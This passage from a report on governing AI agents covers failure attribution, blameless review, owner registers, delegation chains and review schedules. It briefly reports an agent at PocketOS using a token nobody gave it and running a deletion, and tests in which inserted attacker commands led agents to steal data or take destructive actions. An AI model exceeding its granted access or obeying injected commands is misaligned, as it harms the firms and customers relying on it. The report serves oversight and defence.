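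Reviewers who find the right agent can also wrongly believe they understand the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested a method using the older model GPT-4o that identified the right agent in 60% of one group of cases but the right step in only 7%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always named the last step, whatever had happened, scored 67% to 96% on their data. Many of their agents had given up, and the labels marked that point as the failure. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could verify a decisive step in only 66. The rule did little better than chance on those 66. Several published methods beat such rules on other data.

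For some failures, there may be no single right answer about which step went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts labelled 289 logs and differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper also reports that language models did much better when the test allowed several plausible answers and the researchers sampled each model repeatedly.

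Reviewers could therefore use these tools to produce a shortlist of, say, five steps, which is far less work to check than 156. On one set of logs, the method in *ReCast* (2026) ranked the right step first only 36% of the time but had it among the top five 78% of the time.

Even a perfect tool of this kind would not complete a review, because it can identify only steps and agents in the log. At PocketOS it might have flagged the deletion command, or the earlier decision to use a token that nobody had given the agent. It could not have identified the missing delay in Railway's API, because that was not a step any agent took.

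### Whether blamelessness protects the wrong people

Critics of blameless review worry that it helps the people with the most to hide. A phrase such as "the token had excessive permissions" leaves out who decided to issue such tokens, and "staffing was limited" may conceal that a manager rejected three requests for more approvers. A supplier may also call for a blameless discussion just when its customer is about to ask for compensation.

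Reviewers who look for the conditions behind an incident often identify managers whom they would miss if they looked only for a culprit. For example, anyone who asks why the Uber operator was alone will learn that managers had removed the second employee. A review can record such decisions by job title and date without condemning the person who made them. But reviewers must be free to ask about such decisions, and most work for the company they are reviewing. If the Financial Times is right about the phrase missing from Amazon's document, somebody removed a possible condition before anyone at the meeting could discuss it. The retailer should choose a lead reviewer who does not report to the head of refunds, keep every draft, and let the reviewers assign actions to senior managers.

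Blame can also be a useful source of information. Blaming someone shows everyone else which standard the company takes seriously. It also invites the accused person to respond, which may bring out new facts, such as a manager's instruction to skip a check. Recording names can reveal patterns that anonymous reviews might miss, such as the same executive refusing to pay for backups before three separate incidents.

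Reviewers can usually get the same answers by asking why a decision made sense at the time, and people are more likely to answer honestly if they won't be penalised for what they say. The point about patterns is stronger. Recording decisions by job title addresses much of it, but a company also needs a separate procedure for suspected recklessness or repeated neglect. That procedure can use the logs and other records, but not what people told the blameless review, or reviewers will learn much less from the next one.

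People who are protected from blame for the first incident can still be blamed for ignoring the corrective actions they agreed to take. Once the head of engineering has accepted a corrective action, with a deadline and enough staff, failing to carry it out is an ordinary fault.

The retailer can review the facts jointly with a supplier while its lawyers separately pursue any claim for compensation. The supplier should name an owner for each change it agrees to make, and someone at the retailer should check the result. If the payment company refuses to warn the retailer about late confirmations, the retailer can still make the agent stop paying whenever a confirmation is overdue.

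## Keeping assignments valid as agents, models and staff change

Suppose the retailer completes every corrective action on time. A year later, the head of refunds has left, the agent runs on a newer model and can also issue store credit, and customers send 9,000 refund requests a day instead of 6,000. The chart still has a name in every cell, but some of the people named can no longer do the job assigned to them. Seeing to something, in Goodin's sense, includes checking that the process still works, including its assignment of owners.

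### How a sound assignment lapses

When an agent's owner leaves, the company can easily miss that the agent no longer has one. An agent that works through its owner's login stops when the company closes that account, and somebody notices, but an agent with its own credentials keeps running with nobody in charge. The company should choose a successor as soon as the owner gives notice, while the owner can still explain the agent's usual mistakes.

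A new model is harder to notice because the agent's name and permissions stay the same. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that current systems check the token or certificate an agent presents, not the model or instructions behind it. An owner who has learned to spot the old model's errors may miss the new one's, even if the supplier gave proper notice.

A new tool can let an agent change records that it could previously only read. An existing tool can also change while keeping its name. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that makes such changes visible by having the provider sign each version of the tool's definition and declare the permissions the tool needs.

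Oversight weakens as requests increase, even if nobody intends it to. If requests rise to 9,000 and a tenth still go to two approvers, they have 56 seconds for each case instead of 84. One owner can also become responsible for too many agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind borrow the management term "span of control", meaning the number of workers one manager can supervise well, and argue that companies need to find the equivalent limit for agents.

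The last change in the table below is the hardest to track, because an agent can create other agents during a task.

| Change | Sign | Event that should force a decision about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The owner leaves | Alerts go unanswered; the named owner is not on the staff list | Notice of resignation, transfer or long leave |
| The supplier changes the model | Results on planted cases shift | Notice of a new version, or a new version number in the logs |
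| The agent gains a tool | It changes a record for the first time, or reaches more sensitive data | A request to add a tool or permission |
| Volume grows | Approvers have less time per case | Volume 20% above the level at which the company last tested them |
| The agent creates agents | The logs contain identities that nobody registered | The first new agent that can pay, delete or send anything outside the company |

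*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests the signs in the third row. The 20% threshold is only a starting point. After any of these events, the owner should confirm that they still have the knowledge, time and authority for the job, or hand it to someone who does. Until then, the agent should not use the new tool or take the extra work.

### Identities and registers

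IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for uncontrolled growth in the number of agents without central management. It warns that organisations may lose track of where agents came from, and that older and newer agents may not communicate well with each other. It proposes a central system that issues every agent a unique identity, tracks its permissions, and records whether it was acting independently or for a particular user. An Australian Government standard for agentic AI goes further than IMDA on ownership by requiring agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents.

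A register should record ownership separately from delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines ownership as the link between an agent and the human responsible for it, and delegation as a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two times. When the period ends, the agent can no longer trade, but Alice still owns it. If Alice resigned, the company could cancel the delegation at once but would have to find another owner.

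The distinction between valid access and ownership matters more when an agent is shared. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. A second manager's work can therefore continue when the first manager leaves. But if the first manager owned the agent, it still has valid access after that manager leaves but no longer has an owner.

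The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities, because existing access systems assume long-lived human accounts. A stolen credential is less useful if it expires in minutes. The register has to link each short-lived identity to a permanent entry, or nobody will be able to find the owner of an agent that ran briefly and no longer exists. For the refund agent, the permanent entry should include the owner and deputy, the versions of the model and instructions, the tools and limits, the current delegations and their end dates, and the date of the last review.

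IMDA also recommends, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the rule precisely. At each step, the new holder gets only what appears both in the delegator's authority and in the holder's own role:

new authority = delegator's authority ∩ authority of the new role

Prohibitions, by contrast, accumulate as authority is delegated, so nobody further down can remove one. Suppose the customer service manager can read orders and payment records and pay customers up to $500. The manager delegates to an agent whose role allows it to read orders, payment records and staff files and to pay up to $100. The agent can read orders and payment records and pay up to $100, but it cannot read staff files because the manager can't.

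The rule gives little protection when the user has too much authority. For example, a system administrator's agent could inherit the power to delete almost anything. Muruaga adds that individually harmless permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can send those documents to a stranger.

Permissions also go out of date when people change jobs. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same organisational record that governs human delegates, each time that authority matters. If the company cut the manager's limit, the agent's limit could then fall before its next payment, without anyone having to remember to update it.

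### Following one delegation

Suppose the manager asks this agent to find customers whose refunds left out the delivery charge and pay them. The agent creates a sub-agent to search the payment records. The sub-agent needs only read access, but the agent gives it a copy of its own token, which also allows payments. The sub-agent then pays 300 people who were owed nothing.

The record can stop showing who acted as soon as the manager delegates to an agent. The usual login token identifies the human user and not the agent acting for them, according to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. If several agents share the manager's account, there is no standard way to tell them apart, and the log may show only that the manager made 300 payments. Newer systems can exchange the manager's token for one that names both the manager and the agent, which solves the problem for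 a single step of delegation.

When the agent passes work to the sub-agent, the token exchange can record the longer chain too. But Muruaga notes that recording a chain does not narrow the authority passed along it, so a complete record would not have stopped the sub-agent from paying. Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic about the record itself, finding that no deployed protocol can prove, by the third or fourth step, which human authorised which agent to take a particular action. The two findings are compatible, because a token can have room for a chain that the receiving services do not check.

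The trail is weakest at the payment tool. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Otsuka and colleagues report that a call made this way carries no verifiable reference to the consent behind it, and that each tool keeps its own log. The payment company would see 300 requests with a valid credential and nothing to connect them to the manager's instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "attribution gap" and describes such requests as more dangerous than ones with no credential, because they look legitimate.

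*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the deployer's software, rather than the agent, sign a record of each output and the delegations that led to it. A signature would help the two companies agree on what happened and which access to revoke, though it cannot show that a payment was correct. Meanwhile, the retailer can give every delegated task a reference number, have its own systems attach the number to each request, and block payments without one.

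### Keeping a person answerable along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues worry about an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of delegation, where the person who set the task cannot reasonably audit an agent several steps away. They propose, but do not test, "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Inside a company, only the second option is much use, because someone still has to repair the harm, whoever is liable. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a simpler limit, a cap on how many times agents may pass authority on.

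Muruaga tested a system that narrows authority at each step and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. The tests inserted an attacker's command after an agent's first legitimate one, so the result depended on the permissions and not on whether the model resisted. In one set of tests, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The agents also scored 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points lower on their ordinary tasks in the two settings tested. These figures support enforcing limits outside the model. Warnings to the model are less dependable. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) found that telling a delegating model it would be held responsible had mixed effects across models.

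Even a perfect chain may not lead to one faulty agent, because some outcomes have no single point of failure (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks them. Each agent could have a diligent owner and do its job properly, and the customer would still get no refund. The whole workflow therefore needs an owner with authority over both agents.

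### How many agents lack an owner

No survey or audit appears to count agents without a named owner. The nearest figures come from a 2026 survey of organisations by Gravitee, a company that sells API management software, which Otsuka and colleagues cite. Only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, yet on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. The figures are self-reported, and Gravitee has a commercial interest in the problem. An agent on a shared key may also have a good owner, although the key does not identify that person.

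A company can get a better figure by comparing its register with the agent credentials its systems accepted in the past month. Suppose the retailer finds 140 active agents, of which 28 are missing from the register and nine are registered to people who have left. Then 37 agents, or 26%, have no valid owner on record.

The retailer should immediately suspend any of the 37 agents that can make payments or delete data, and give the employees using the others two weeks to register them. It should not block all 37, because Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict identity rules can drive useful agents into unsanctioned channels, where nobody logs what they do. Registering a low-risk agent should take minutes, or people will avoid it.

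### Reviewing changes without reviewing too often

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what triggers a review. Its examples are technical changes such as a model update, changes in the business, poor or unusual performance, and new regulation. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Updating a model or adjusting an agent's autonomy may need a full governance review, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. A company should also make the departure of an owner a trigger, which IMDA's examples don't include.

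Regular reviews catch changes that triggers miss. The following schedule would suit the retailer.

| Stakes | Example | Regular review | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sorting claims | Yearly | Owner, purpose and tools |
| Medium | Small refunds, under a daily limit | Every three months | The same, plus a sample of decisions and a test of the emergency stop |
| High | Mass payments to customers | Monthly | The same, plus planted cases and every current delegation |

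If the retailer has 40 low-stakes agents, 15 medium and five high, this makes 160 reviews a year. At six hours of staff time each, they take 960 hours. Reviewing every agent monthly would take 4,320 hours, and the extra 3,360 would occupy about two full-time employees. It might also make the reviews worse, because people who confirm the same details every month will probably stop reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that automatic systems can also reassign tasks too readily, sending them back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest a cooling-off period. Changes of human owner need one too, because some knowledge of the agent is lost at each handover.

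### Widening and narrowing an agent's authority

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, widened its coding agents' authority in stages, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. In October 2025 it made two of them available only to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without access to outside tools through MCP. It added central logging and tested its safeguards before it began extending access to developers elsewhere in government.

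Tomašev and colleagues would also give an agent more authority as its record improves, but they warn that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A year of correct small refunds is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle large ones correctly. If the retailer wants to raise the $200 limit to $300, it should test the agent on refunds between those amounts while people still approve them.

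Suppose 250 of the 600 large refunds in the original 6,000 daily requests fall in this range. If 2% are wrong, that is five mistakes a day, and hurried approvers catch half of them. Raising the limit would let another 2.5 through each day. The approvers would have 144 seconds for each of the remaining 350 cases, but to make up for this they would have to raise their catch rate on those cases from 50% to about 86%, which seems unlikely. The change makes more sense if the agent is unusually accurate in this range. If careful reviewers found no mistakes in 600 such refunds, the true error rate would probably be below 0.5%, and raising the limit would let through at most about 0.6 extra mistakes a day. That review would take 40 hours at four minutes a case.

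Narrowing an agent's authority or stopping it should require much less evidence than widening its authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's tokens all along the chain when its record suddenly worsens or it behaves suspiciously. The retailer could automatically return the limit to $200 after one unexplained payment and keep it there until the owner finds the cause.

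### Loss of basic skills

An owner can also stay in the job but lose the ability to do it. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, and that a company may have nobody who can do critical work by hand when an agent fails. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and practice to keep them. This is the problem Bainbridge described, except that the next head of refunds may never have decided a refund without an agent.

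Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, and giving junior staff tasks slightly beyond their present ability. At the retailer, each approver might decide 20 small refunds a week without seeing the agent's answer. At four minutes each, that would take 80 minutes.

The retailer should also practise working without the agent. About 225 requests for small refunds arrive in an average hour, and deciding them by hand would take 15 hours of work. Skilled staff could not keep up for long, so the exercise should establish which customers they would help first.
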